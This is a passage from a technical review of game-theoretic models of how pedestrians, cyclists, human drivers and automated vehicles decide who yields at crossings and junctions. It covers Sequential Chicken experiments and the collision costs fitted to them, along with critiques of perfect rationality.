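Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, wanted simulated traffic for testing automated driving systems. They use the rules of the road to decide which car leads. When two cars approach a junction, the one nearer the entrance leads. If the distances are too similar for a driver to tell apart, a car coming from the right leads. If neither comes from the right, a car going straight leads one that is turning. Once both are inside the junction, the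 one nearer its exit leads.

Li and colleagues depart from the textbook game because drivers need time to react, so a follower cannot see what the leader is doing at that instant. Their follower therefore picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. The leader chooses its own action expecting the follower to use this rule.

In the running example, a driver who follows could lose 20 seconds by going but at most 6 by yielding, and so yields. A pedestrian who follows could lose 40 seconds by crossing but at most 6 by waiting, and so waits. The outcomes are the same as before, but the follower now gives way without having seen the leader act. This works only if the two agree about who leads. If both think they are followers, both wait, and if both think they are leaders, they come into conflict.

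With more than two cars, each driver considers its interaction with each nearby car separately, then chooses the acceleration whose worst result across those interactions is best. If four cars reach a crossroads together from different directions, each has the car on its right as its leader, so none of them moves. Li and colleagues break the deadlock by letting stopped cars edge forward at random. The first car to move becomes the leader for the others, which then follow in turn.

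They tested the model lightly against video of a junction in Canmore, Alberta, using snapshots to judge by eye how well it matched two scenes, one with three vehicles and one with four. The junction had traffic lights, so they included only vehicles that were allowed to enter. They also tested the model on randomly generated junctions, with 100 runs for each combination of road count and car count. No run with two or four cars at a three-way or four-way junction ended in a collision or a deadlock. With ten cars at a five-way junction, 84% of runs succeeded.

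In the newer model, about 3% of runs with six cars at a four-way junction failed. In an earlier model, where cars chose "stop" or "go" from a payoff table without a leader, nearly half the runs with six cars ended in deadlock. This suggests that assigning an order helps a great deal, although the earlier model also ignored how cars speed up and slow down. Most collisions in the newer model happened when two or more cars edged forward at once to break a deadlock.

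### The car that always yields

A player commits by fixing an action in advance and letting others know. This usually helps the player, as when a driver approaches too fast to stop. An automated car that always brakes for people instead commits to yielding. In the running example, the pedestrian's best action is then to cross, whoever moves first, and the car loses 4 seconds in every encounter.

Human drivers may fail to stop. If the chance of this is e, a pedestrian loses 40e seconds on average by crossing and 4 seconds by waiting for the car to pass. A pedestrian who thinks e is above one in ten should therefore wait, even when moving first.

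*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to examine what happens when pedestrians no longer doubt that a car will yield. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A pedestrian who knows that an automated car is neither, and that it obeys the law, can cross in front of it without fear. According to UC Santa Cruz, this could make neighbourhoods better for pedestrians, but it could also make automated cars so slow in town that fewer people adopt them.

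The argument holds only if the car has room to brake and pedestrians can tell automated cars from others. By the entry game's formulas, even an automated car at 50 km/h cannot stop in time for somebody who steps out less than 28 metres away. Millard-Ball's paper makes the point about telling cars apart, according to The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. While both kinds of car share the road, people who cannot tell them apart may keep waiting.

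Bjørnskau and colleagues looked for this effect among people who regularly met self-driving shuttle buses in Norway. They interviewed pedestrians and cyclists on the street in Oslo and in Kongsberg, a town of about 22,000, once before the shuttles started and three times afterwards. They expected people to be cautious at first and to take advantage of the shuttles after a few months.

Most pedestrians in Kongsberg said that they gave way, and their reported yielding did not decline over time. The answers of cyclists in Oslo fit the prediction better. On a scale from 1 (never yield) to 10 (always yield), their average fell from 6.65 in June 2019 to 4.31 in September, and the share who said they never yielded rose from 3% to 30%. Only 32 cyclists answered in June, so the 3% was one person. Most cyclists in September still agreed that people should give way to the shuttle.

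Bjørnskau and colleagues conclude that the game-theoretic prediction has limited support. Their surveys are a weak test of it, however, because the shuttle's commitment to stopping was not known. Between 15% and 25% of respondents were unsure that it would stop for them, and experience did not make them surer. They had reason for doubt, because video from Oslo showed that the shuttles often failed to yield when the rules required it.

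A German study by Şahin and colleagues, cited by Bjørnskau and colleagues, matched the conditions of the argument more closely. Participants who were told that the automated vehicles would always yield tended to yield less themselves. Other studies cited by Bjørnskau and colleagues had mixed results. Drivers in another Norwegian trial gave way less often to automated vehicles than to ordinary ones, while pedestrians in a study by Kalatian and Farooq waited longer before crossing when automated vehicles were present.

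The payoffs may also have differed from those in the game. In a pedestrian street, stepping aside for a slow bus takes almost no time or effort, so people may care little about who goes first as long as they do not collide. The shuttles ran at no more than 18 km/h with a steward on board. Robotaxis travel at ordinary city speeds, where giving way delays pedestrians more and a wrong guess is far more dangerous, so the surveys are weak evidence of how people will treat robotaxis.

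### Contested order

All three models predict a single outcome by fixing in advance who leads, but they do so differently. With the payoffs of the running example, a pedestrian at a kerb crosses in front of an approaching car if the pedestrian leads, as in the entry game. If the car leads, as in the shared-space model, the car goes. The choice of leader therefore determines which of the two equilibria the model predicts.

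Road users often compete over who moves first. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes how drivers at unsignalised intersections communicate right of way and timing implicitly, for example by creeping forward or hesitating. A pedestrian who puts a foot on the crossing and a driver who chooses not to slow down are both trying to become the leader, and each may believe they have succeeded.

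In one simulation by Li and colleagues, a car with the right of way paused for a third vehicle, and another driver, who ignored the assigned roles, took the pause as a sign of caution and went first. Games played step by step can predict this reversal because the order emerges as the two vehicles approach each other, whereas fixed roles based on distance or traffic rules cannot.

A fixed order of moves also removes conflict from the predictions. In the mixed equilibrium of the static game, the pedestrian and driver come into conflict in 3.9% of encounters. With backward induction they never come into conflict, whoever leads, because the follower always sees the leader's move and replies correctly. A leader-follower model can therefore estimate how often people nearly collide only if its followers sometimes misjudge the situation or make errors.

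## Sequential games played step by step as road users approach

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) presents Sequential Chicken, a repeated game in which an automated vehicle meets a pedestrian or another vehicle. The game has no rule for who leads. If only one player slows down, that player goes second.

The practical motive was that people may take advantage of a vehicle that always yields. In trials of automated minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, people learned within a few days that the bus would stop for any obstacle. Some then stepped in front of it on purpose, mostly for fun, as Camara and Fox (2020) report in *Game Theory For Self-Driving Cars*.

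### Boxes, turns and two speeds

Two players approach a conflict point at right angles. The model divides each path into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose SLOW, which moves them one box, or FAST, which moves them two. They cannot stop, swerve or signal, so each learns about the other only by seeing the other's position.

In the version that Soni and Fox (2026) tested in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, a collision occurs when both players are in the last two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, at the same time. If only one box counted, a FAST player could jump over the conflict point. Each player loses U seconds in a collision and is otherwise penalized only for delay.

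Let v(y, x) be the pair of payoffs that the players can expect when the vehicle is y boxes from the conflict point and the pedestrian is x boxes away. The next turn leads to one of four positions:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| **Vehicle FAST** | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

Each entry in this small game is the value of a later game. The value of the current position is what the players can expect from a Nash equilibrium of the small game, including the effect of time lost on the way. Both players move at least one box per turn, so the game must end, and a computer can work backward from the end, solving a static game at each step (backward induction).

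In most positions, the vehicle and pedestrian are not competing for the crossing. Soni and Fox's vehicle plays the game only if it and the pedestrian would arrive so close together that they would collide at their current speeds. This avoids a flaw in the static mixed equilibrium, which assumes they are competing even when the car is a minute away.

### The last stage that matters

Suppose both players are three boxes from the conflict point. If both go FAST, both land in box 1 and collide. If both go SLOW, both land in box 2, from which either speed takes them into box 0 or 1, so they collide one turn later. If only one goes SLOW, the other passes safely and the one who yielded loses T seconds.

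| | Pedestrian yields (SLOW) | Pedestrian goes (FAST) |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle yields (SLOW)** | Both lose U | Vehicle loses T |
| **Vehicle goes (FAST)** | Pedestrian loses T | Both lose U |

As long as U is larger than T, there are two pure equilibria, in which one player yields and the other goes. There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the chance that the other player yields. A player who yields expects to lose pU + (1 − p)T, and a player who goes expects to lose (1 − p)U. Setting these equal gives:

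p = (U − T) / (2U − T)

With a penalty of 3 seconds for a collision and 1 second for yielding, each player yields with probability 2/5, or 0.4. With a collision penalty of 100 seconds, the probability is 99/199, or about 0.497. The probability stays below one half however large the collision penalty U becomes, because at this distance both players yielding is as bad as both going.

The model needs a rule for choosing among the three equilibria, because two strangers have no shared history to guide them. Fox and colleagues' rule, called meta-strategy convergence, starts from an equal mixture of the reasonable equilibria, leaving out asymmetric ones where possible. It then applies fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly picks the best reply to the other's past choices, until the choices settle. When the players have identical costs, the rule selects the mixed equilibrium, since nothing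 determines which of them should go first.

### Why yielding becomes likelier

Further away, the players risk less if both go FAST. From five boxes, they would reach three boxes and play another round. With U = 3 and T = 1, each player's expected loss in that round is 1.8 seconds, so 1.8 replaces 3 as the loss when neither yields.

If both players go SLOW from five boxes, each loses a second and they reach four boxes. A player who yields from there has to yield twice to stay clear. The expected loss from four boxes is 2.2 seconds, for a total of 3.2. If only one player yields at five boxes, that player still loses 1 second. Each player is then indifferent when 3.2p + (1 − p) = 1.8(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2, half the probability of yielding at three boxes.

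The table below repeats this calculation for longer distances, with T set to one second. Two players who both keep going FAST from 15 boxes pass through every distance shown.

| Boxes from the conflict point | Chance of yielding, U = 3 | Chance of yielding, U = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2% | 19% |
| 11 | 5% | 42% |
| 7 | 13% | 57% |
| 5 | 20% | 58% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% |

These are calculations from the rules of the game, not published results. Soni and Fox describe the probability as rising gradually towards one half. In these calculations, with the larger penalty for a collision, it rises a little above one half before falling back.

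The penalty for a collision, U, mostly determines how early players start to yield. With U = 3 they start late, and about 20% of contests that begin at 15 boxes end in a collision. With U = 100 they start much further out, and the collision rate falls to about 0.6%. In both cases each player expects to lose at least the one second they would lose by letting the other pass, so on average they gain nothing by competing to go first.

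### Why some chance of not yielding remains

Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal of intent, the best behaviour for both players must include some probability of a collision, since a vehicle that is certain to yield never gets through. This conclusion depends on choosing the mixed equilibrium. If both players already accept that pedestrians go first, the vehicle always waits, the pedestrian always goes and they never collide.

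Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call the remaining chance of a collision a credible threat, but recognise that no engineer should program a vehicle to carry it out. They point out that causing a death deliberately is a far graver crime than causing one by accident. Mathematically, the other player only has to incur some penalty for not yielding, which need not be an injury. A small penalty that occurs often can replace a large one that occurs rarely. Camara and Fox suggest using the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close. Proxemics, the study of personal space, offers a scale for this. The anthropologist Edward Hall put the "intimate" zone at up to 0.45 metres from the body and the "personal" zone at 0.45 to 1.2 metres.

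The basic model gives both players the same collision cost, although a collision usually hurts a pedestrian far more than a driver. Published accounts disagree on what happens when the costs differ. Camara and Fox write that the weaker player yields more often, whereas Soni and Fox write that the stronger player yields less often and the weaker player's probabilities stay the same.

The mixed equilibrium gives neither result. As in the static game, each player's chance of yielding depends on the other's costs. If a collision costs the pedestrian 100 seconds and the driver 3, at three boxes the driver yields 49.7% of the time and the pedestrian 40%. The pattern in the published accounts probably comes from the rule for selecting an equilibrium. In fictitious play, the pedestrian soon finds that yielding is the better reply because they have more to lose, and the driver then learns to go.

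### Board games and walking games

Fox and colleagues' model does not specify the penalty for a collision, so researchers had to estimate it from behaviour. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) reports the first attempt, in which 16 people played Sequential Chicken in pairs on a cross-shaped board. Each player started ten squares from the intersection. On every turn, both players secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, revealed their cards together and moved.

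In the first three games, the players imagined they were commuting to work. In three more games, the first player across won two chocolates and the second won one, but neither won any if they collided. With chocolates at stake, the players collided more often, and the winner's average lead shrank from 1.37 squares to 1.13.

The researchers then looked for the collision cost and the value of time that made the recorded moves most likely. People sometimes made moves that had zero or near-zero probability under the strict model, so the researchers assumed that one move in ten was random. Only the ratio of the two costs seemed to matter, and the best fit had a collision cost of about zero.

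Taken literally, this result undermines the model. Players who lose nothing by colliding should always choose FAST, so SLOW cards would come only from the random moves, and only one card in 20 would be SLOW. The researchers offered the experiment as an illustration of their method and did not claim that the players were realistic.

In the next version, described in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues had nine pairs of people walk along 0.4-metre squares marked on a floor while a laser scanner tracked them. An experimenter called a turn about every two seconds, and the players held up their cards and moved. In the best-fitting model, a collision was as bad as a delay of two thirds of a turn, or about 1.3 seconds, and 11% of moves were random. The researchers suggested that this value was low because the players felt safe in a laboratory, some saw the game as a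 race, and bumping into another volunteer is less unpleasant than bumping into a stranger.

Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, then let nine pairs walk naturally towards each other from six metres away. They cut the recordings into turns of about 0.09 seconds and classed movement above one metre per second as FAST. Only 14 of the 45 games had usable tracks. In the best fit, a collision was as bad as losing about half a turn, and 11% of moves were again random.

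The two walking results look similar, but a turn in the second experiment was more than 20 times shorter, so half a turn is only about 0.04 seconds. Nobody walking down a corridor would accept a collision to save that little time. If the cost in turns hardly changes when the turns become much shorter, the fit may reflect how the researchers divided up time more than what people care about. Camara and Fox's 2022 review gives the result from the walking experiments as around 3 seconds, which matches neither figure.

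### Virtual reality

Virtual reality lets researchers study how people react to an approaching car without risking injury. In *Towards game theoretic AV controllers*, Camara, Dickinson and colleagues (2019) recorded 55 encounters between 11 people and a virtual car. The car used Sequential Chicken to choose between 30 and 15 km/h, and it never stopped. The participants, who had been asked to cross as they would in everyday life, usually slowed down as soon as they saw the car and let it pass. They crossed first only nine times. The researchers estimated that avoiding a collision was worth about eight times as much as saving 0.02 seconds, or about 0.16 seconds.

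Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, seem to describe the same experiment, since the numbers of people and encounters are identical. However, they counted six crossings instead of nine. Their best fit gave a collision a penalty of 330 and time a value of zero, which makes a collision infinitely worse than any delay. They acknowledge that their data may not distinguish a penalty of 330 from a much larger one.

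They ran two further experiments. In one, nine people met the same car and crossed first in 12 of 130 encounters (9%). In the other, six people met a smaller vehicle on a park path, which could slow to 4 km/h, and crossed first in 30 of 88 (34%). The best fit was 330 to zero both times, so the fitted cost did not reflect the largest change in behaviour between the experiments, the rise in how often people crossed first. The researchers attribute that rise to the vehicle's lower speed. They also had to treat 32% of moves as random in the first of these experiments and 21% in the second.

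Camara, Dickinson and Fox see the high collision cost as a sign that people behave more realistically in virtual reality than in a laboratory game. That is plausible, but nobody had told the participants how the car would behave, and it never stopped. A person who thinks a car won't stop will wait at the kerb whether or not they are playing a game with it.

### A real vehicle

For the 2026 trial, Soni and Fox put the model on a small one-passenger automated vehicle. For safety, they limited it to 0.2 metres per second, and they slowed the pedestrians by a factor of about 3.5 from normal walking speed by having them place one foot in every floor tile. A person in the vehicle held down a switch that cut the power when released. Soni and Fox told participants that the vehicle would change speed to let them pass or try to pass in front of them, and that the experimenter would stop the crossing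 if their safety was at risk.

Each of 27 pedestrians made 20 crossings. In 572 of the 5,773 recorded data points, the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to collide. Pedestrians eventually went first in 57% of these contested cases. This percentage is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. This adjustment was meant to produce close contests, and it pushes the result towards an even split.

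The vehicle hit nobody, but the experimenter made three emergency stops. Each was for a pedestrian who later admitted to deliberately testing the switch and said they would have been less bold without it.

Soni and Fox compared how often pedestrians yielded at each distance from the conflict point with the model's predictions for several collision penalties, from 2 seconds to a million. A penalty of U = 3 seconds fit best. Between four metres and one metre away, the predicted curve followed the data closely. Within one metre, the predicted probability of yielding approaches one half, while the observed probability approached one. Soni and Fox consider this mismatch unimportant because pedestrians rarely got that close without yielding.

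### Why the fitted cost is so low

Most people would give up far more than three seconds to avoid being hit by a car, and Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions of seconds. The safety measures explain part of the gap. A vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second is unlikely to injure anyone, and the participants knew that someone was ready to stop it, so they had little to fear except having to abandon a crossing.

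Personal space is another possible explanation. The model's collision cost applies whenever both players are in the last two boxes, whether or not they touch. The pedestrian's boxes were 0.2 metres long, so the last two cover 0.4 metres, a little less than Hall's intimate zone. A pedestrian might reasonably give up three seconds to keep a vehicle from passing uncomfortably close. Soni and Fox favour this explanation, which would also account for people freezing when the vehicle got very near. They fitted a single cost to both close passes and collisions, so their experiment cannot separate this explanation from the effect of the safety operator.

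The slow movement may also have distorted the estimate. Only the ratio of the collision cost to the cost of yielding affects behaviour in the model, so if the participants' cost of yielding was higher than the model assumes, the estimated collision cost is too low by the same factor. In the model, yielding once puts a player one box behind. In the trial, a vehicle a metre and a half long would have taken 7.5 seconds to clear a point. If participants expected to wait that long, the ratio that Soni and Fox found would imply a collision cost several times higher than three seconds, though still far below a million.

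The size of the boxes could also have affected the collision cost. Soni and Fox chose the size by hand to get enough contested cases to analyse and enough boxes to show the shape of the curve. They note that if the boxes were very small and both players knew each other's exact position and speed, there would never be a contest, because one player would always be slightly closer and would go first. The boxes therefore stand in for people's uncertainty about distance and speed.

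### What one fitted cost can show

The 2026 result is some evidence for the model. The researchers adjusted one number, and the model produced the shape of the curve, with yielding rare at four metres and common near the conflict point. But many other models would produce a similar shape. A pedestrian who ignores the vehicle's incentives and becomes more cautious as it gets closer would also yield rarely at first and often later, much as in the gap acceptance formula. Soni and Fox did not compare their model with such an alternative, though they have made the data available so that others can.

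The fitted collision cost of 3 seconds also depends on the assumption that both players choose optimally and have the same costs, but the researchers had programmed the vehicle with a collision cost of 100 seconds. In a mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian's chance of yielding depends on the vehicle's cost, so pedestrians in equilibrium with this vehicle would have behaved roughly as in the U = 100 column of the table above, yielding 42% of the time at 11 boxes, or 2.2 metres. Instead, their behaviour best matched a cost of 3. Soni and Fox acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that future models should allow for players who are unsure of each other's costs.

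The collision costs fitted in these experiments ranged from zero to effectively infinite, depending on the setting and on how the researchers divided up space and time. This variation matters more because a cost fitted in one setting did not predict how people behaved in another, so each experiment needed a new fit.

A better test, which none of these experiments ran, would change only the vehicle's collision cost between groups of pedestrians. If people play the mixed equilibrium, those who face a vehicle with a higher cost should start to yield further out once they have learned how it behaves. If they are simply cautious, they should start to yield closer in, because a vehicle that yields more readily gives them less reason to hold back.

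## The high rationality that static and sequential games share

The pedestrian in a static game, the driver who moves first and the players of Sequential Chicken all choose without error, unless a researcher adds random moves. Game theorists call this perfect rationality, meaning that each player has correct beliefs about the other and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Each kind of game relies on the parts of this assumption differently.

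### The parts of the assumption

Error-free choice means always taking the better action, however small its advantage. A pedestrian is as certain to cross when it saves a tenth of a second as when it saves ten seconds. Correct beliefs mean that each player correctly expects what the other will do. Each player may also need to know what the other stands to gain or lose, and must be able to solve the game, which can take a lot of arithmetic even for a single choice. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) gives a left-turning driver three possible accelerations and an oncoming driver five, which makes 15 outcomes and 30 payoffs.

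| | Static game | Leader-follower game | Game played step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error-free choice** | Both players, once | Both players, once each | Both players, at every step |
| **Correct beliefs about the other's choice** | Both players | Leader only, about the follower's reply | Both players, about this step and all later ones |
| **Knowledge of the other's payoffs** | Both players, unless experience has taught them what to expect | Leader only | Both players |
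| **Computation** | One payoff table | The follower's best reply to each action | A payoff table for every pair of positions |

Kalantari adds self-interest to the list, on the grounds that conventional game theory assumes people do not care about one another's payoffs. Game theory does not require this assumption. A courteous driver who dislikes making pedestrians wait has a lower payoff for going first, and can still maximise their payoff without error. Most models of crossings leave courtesy out, but this is a fault in their payoffs, not in their assumption of rationality.

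In a static game, the hardest assumption to justify is that each player correctly predicts what the other will do. Even if the pedestrian and driver in the running example know each other's payoffs, and each knows that the other never makes an error, the pedestrian may cross expecting the driver to yield while the driver goes expecting the pedestrian to wait. Each has chosen the best reply to a reasonable expectation, but the result is a conflict. In 1995 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved that two such players are sure to have equilibrium beliefs if each also knows what the other expects. Strangers at a kerb have little evidence of each other's expectations, since they rarely make eye contact or signal to each other.

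A follower needs no such beliefs, because the leader has already acted, but the leader has to trust the follower to choose correctly. A pedestrian who steps out first is safe only if the driver prefers losing 4 seconds to losing 20 and acts on that preference in time.

In a sequential game, this trust has to cover every step of the approach. In Sequential Chicken, players sometimes yield at five boxes only because they expect to play the mixed equilibrium if both continue to three. A pedestrian who is sure that the driver will always give way at three boxes has no reason to yield at five. Backward induction also requires players to keep this trust after seeing a mistake. If a pedestrian waits when they should have crossed, the driver must still expect no further mistakes.

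### A pedestrian with more to lose

Suppose the pedestrian in the running example is carrying a small child, which raises their penalty for a conflict from 40 seconds to 80. In the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian still crosses 3 times in 11, but the driver yields with probability 0.927 instead of 0.857.

To respond this way, drivers must know that this pedestrian has more to lose. They can see a child in someone's arms, but not a bad knee or the memory of an earlier accident.

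Choosing a different equilibrium doesn't help, because the two pure equilibria stay the same, and a pedestrian who moves first still crosses, however large the penalty for a conflict. The penalty matters only if the pedestrian allows for mistakes by the driver. If it doubles to 80 seconds, the pedestrian should then accept at most a 1 in 20 risk that the driver fails to stop, down from 1 in 10.

Economists have tested the prediction in laboratory games that have only a mixed equilibrium. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, used a version of matching pennies in which one player chose top or bottom and the other chose left or right. The first player earned 80 cents at top-left or bottom-right and 40 cents otherwise, and the second earned 80 cents when the first earned 40, and vice versa. Of the first players, 48% chose top, close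 to the 50% that the equilibrium predicts.

Goeree and Holt then raised the first player's payoff at top-left to 320 cents. In equilibrium, that player still chooses top half the time, but 96% of participants in that role chose it. When Goeree and Holt cut the payoff to 44 cents, only 8% chose top.

The people who chose top for the chance of 320 cents were acting sensibly. In equilibrium their opponents choose left 12.5% of the time, but in the experiment 16% did. Calculating from these percentages, that small difference made top worth 85 cents on average and bottom 74. The opponents who chose left made the mistake, since they could expect 42 cents, compared with 78 for choosing right. A few costly errors by one group were enough to justify a large change in the other's behaviour.

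These players faced each game only once, so they had no chance to learn. In Ochs (1995), *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, people played repeatedly, and their choices still depended on their own payoffs.

Evidence from the street supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Zhang and Fricker (2022), in *Smart Interaction*, cite studies in which older pedestrians were more likely to wait at the kerb and to hesitate before crossing. Collisions do more harm to older people, but older people also walk more slowly, which would make them more cautious even if a conflict were no worse for them than for anyone else.

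### Actions with zero probability

In Bjørnskau's zebra crossing game, the cyclist prefers riding across in front of a stopped car to walking. The cyclist is modeled as making no errors, so the probability of getting off is exactly zero.

This makes the model impossible to fit in the usual way. Researchers normally look for the payoffs that maximize the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to everything they observed. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the separate encounters. If 999 cyclists ride across and one gets off, a model in which every cyclist rides has a likelihood of 1 × 1 × … × 0 = 0. A model in which every cyclist walks also has a likelihood of zero, although it is wrong 999 times instead of once, so comparing likelihoods gives no reason to prefer either model.

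The Sequential Chicken board game study had this problem and handled it by treating one move in ten as random. The mixed equilibrium of the running example avoids the problem because it gives all four outcomes a nonzero probability, but that equilibrium is the one that fails when the pedestrian's own costs change.

Zhang and Fricker also argue that Nash equilibrium leaves out real behaviour, citing their earlier study, which often observed people walking across while the driver yielded. Those people were pedestrians, who could not choose to ride instead. For them, crossing in front of a yielding driver is an equilibrium, so the example does not support the claim. The broader argument does not depend on this example, since a single cyclist who dismounts in front of a stopped car is enough to produce the zero.

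Such a cyclist has not necessarily made an error. Zhang and Fricker suggest that cyclists may not know whether a driver is aggressive, in which case getting off could be a sensible precaution. The cyclist may also care about obeying the law, which would mean the model's ranking is wrong, or may get off out of habit. Uncertainty about drivers requires a game with incomplete information, a preference for obeying the law requires different payoffs, and habit requires a model of error.

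### Reasoning a limited number of steps

One way to relax the assumption is to keep error-free choice but give up correct beliefs. Kalantari illustrates why with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, which predicts people's choices poorly. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, and someone who expects the others to pick 33 should pick 22. Even a perfect reasoner should pick a number above 0 if some of the others stop this reasoning early.

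Level-k reasoning is a model of this kind of thinking in which each player assumes that the other reasons one step less deeply. A level-0 player does not think strategically. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on.

Traffic researchers usually model level-0 drivers as aggressive. In *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network* (2019), which simulates traffic for testing automated vehicles, a level-0 driver assumes that everyone else will give way. In *Adaptive Robust Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), level-0 drivers treat other vehicles as stationary obstacles, which has much the same effect. Level-1 drivers expect others to be aggressive, so they drive cautiously. Level-2 drivers behave much like level-0 drivers, so the second paper's model includes only levels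 0 and 1.

The running example alternates in the same way:

| Level | Expects the other to | Pedestrian | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give way | Crosses | Goes |
| 1 | Go first | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Give way | Crosses | Goes |

The model can predict coordination failures, which the pure equilibria cannot. Two level-1 players both hesitate, and two level-2 players come into conflict. If half of all pedestrians and half of all drivers are at level 1 and the rest are at level 2, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of encounters.

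These predictions depend heavily on how level 0 is defined. If level-0 players always gave way, every action in the table would reverse. *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving* (Sarkar, 2022) also points out that people following a very simple rule have no reason to stick to it as an encounter unfolds. For example, a driver who treats a pedestrian as a stationary obstacle will soon see the pedestrian move. Sarkar therefore builds a more sophisticated level 0, whose behaviour can change during the encounter.

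Level-k reasoning does not fix the own-payoff failure either. A level-1 pedestrian waits because they expect the driver to go, and a level-2 pedestrian crosses because they expect the driver to yield. Neither would act differently if the penalty for a conflict were 80 seconds instead of 40.

A related model, the cognitive hierarchy, does better here. Dang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality*, point out that level-k reasoning may predict badly when the other player is not exactly one level below. In a cognitive hierarchy, players expect the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. A pedestrian might expect most drivers to be cautious and a few to be aggressive. With the running example's payoffs, the pedestrian should cross only if fewer than one driver in seven is aggressive.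 If the loss from a conflict is 80 seconds, the limit falls to about one in fourteen.

These limits correspond to drivers' yielding rates of 0.857 and 0.927 in the mixed equilibrium. In the cognitive hierarchy, the figures describe how confident a pedestrian must be before crossing. It is more natural for the pedestrian's own costs to affect the confidence needed to cross than to affect how often drivers yield.

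Both models still predict one definite action for each person in a given situation. Suppose one pedestrian meets the same situation 20 times and crosses 5 times. Every level predicts either 0 or 20 crossings, so the likelihood of this data is again zero. A mixture of levels can explain why people differ, but not why one person with the same beliefs acts differently in identical situations.

Researchers therefore have to add noise to these models before fitting them to such data. Dang and colleagues do this by combining levels of reasoning with a rule that makes better actions more likely but not certain. They call the result a quantal cognitive hierarchy, although in their formula each level responds only to the level directly below, as in level-k reasoning.

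Level-k players without noise are still useful when nobody needs to fit them to data. Li and colleagues added them to simulated junctions to check whether their leader-follower rules still worked when drivers made decisions by a different method.

### Habits and distorted odds

Evolutionary game theory removes the need for computation. It describes a population in which habits that pay better spread, perhaps because people copy what works. Let p be the share of pedestrians who cross and q the share of drivers who yield. In the standard version, called the replicator equation, a habit grows in proportion to its advantage. For the running example, this gives:

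dp/dt = p(1 − p)(42q − 36)
dq/dt = q(1 − q)(22p − 6)

Crossing spreads when more than 6/7 of drivers yield, and yielding spreads when more than 3/11 of pedestrians cross. The population is in balance at the mixed equilibrium, but almost any small departure grows until everyone follows one convention, either pedestrians first or cars first.

The pedestrian's costs now affect which convention drivers and pedestrians settle on. Suppose that a quarter of pedestrians cross and nine in ten drivers yield at the start, and both groups adapt at the same speed. They settle on pedestrians going first if the conflict cost is 40 seconds, but on cars going first if it is 80. This is more believable than the result that cautious pedestrians cross as often as before.

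Chen and colleagues built a model of this kind in 2016 for crossings without signals. It combines an evolutionary game with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people facing risky choices judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. According to Kalantari, the model also uses a cellular automaton, a simulation that moves people and cars between the cells of a grid.

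Overweighting small probabilities could strongly affect a pedestrian's decision to cross. With the weighting curve that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, a loss with a 10% chance counts as much as one with a 17% chance would without distortion. In the running example, a pedestrian who leads would wait once the chance that the driver fails to stop passed about 4%, instead of 10%. This calculation applies only the distortion of probabilities and leaves out the rest of the theory. The pedestrian still always picks the action that looks best, so the theory on its own predicts a definite action.

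Kalantari calls the results of checking the model against video promising. Zhang and Fricker object that it has many parameters to calibrate, which makes it hard to extend to more complicated encounters. The many parameters also make a good match harder to interpret, because the spread of habits, the distorted odds or the movement rules could each have produced it. Wei, Cui and Li (2018), in *Evolution mechanism of conflict between pedestrian and vehicle*, have also applied evolutionary game theory to these conflicts.

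### The case for keeping equilibrium

Equilibrium is still useful despite these objections because it provides a benchmark with no psychological parameters to adjust. Once the payoffs are fixed, a researcher cannot explain away a failed prediction by changing the players' assumed skill. Goeree and Holt found one version of each of their games in which behaviour closely matched the equilibrium and another in which it did not. Comparing the two showed them which features of the payoffs people respond to but the theory leaves out.

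Another defence is that people can reach an equilibrium through experience, without calculating anything. Bjørnskau and colleagues cite work that uses evolutionary game theory to explain who yields at crossroads and when drivers meeting in the dark dip their headlights. This defence is strongest for conventions such as letting pedestrians go first. It gives little support to the mixed equilibrium, because that equilibrium is unstable under the replicator equation above.

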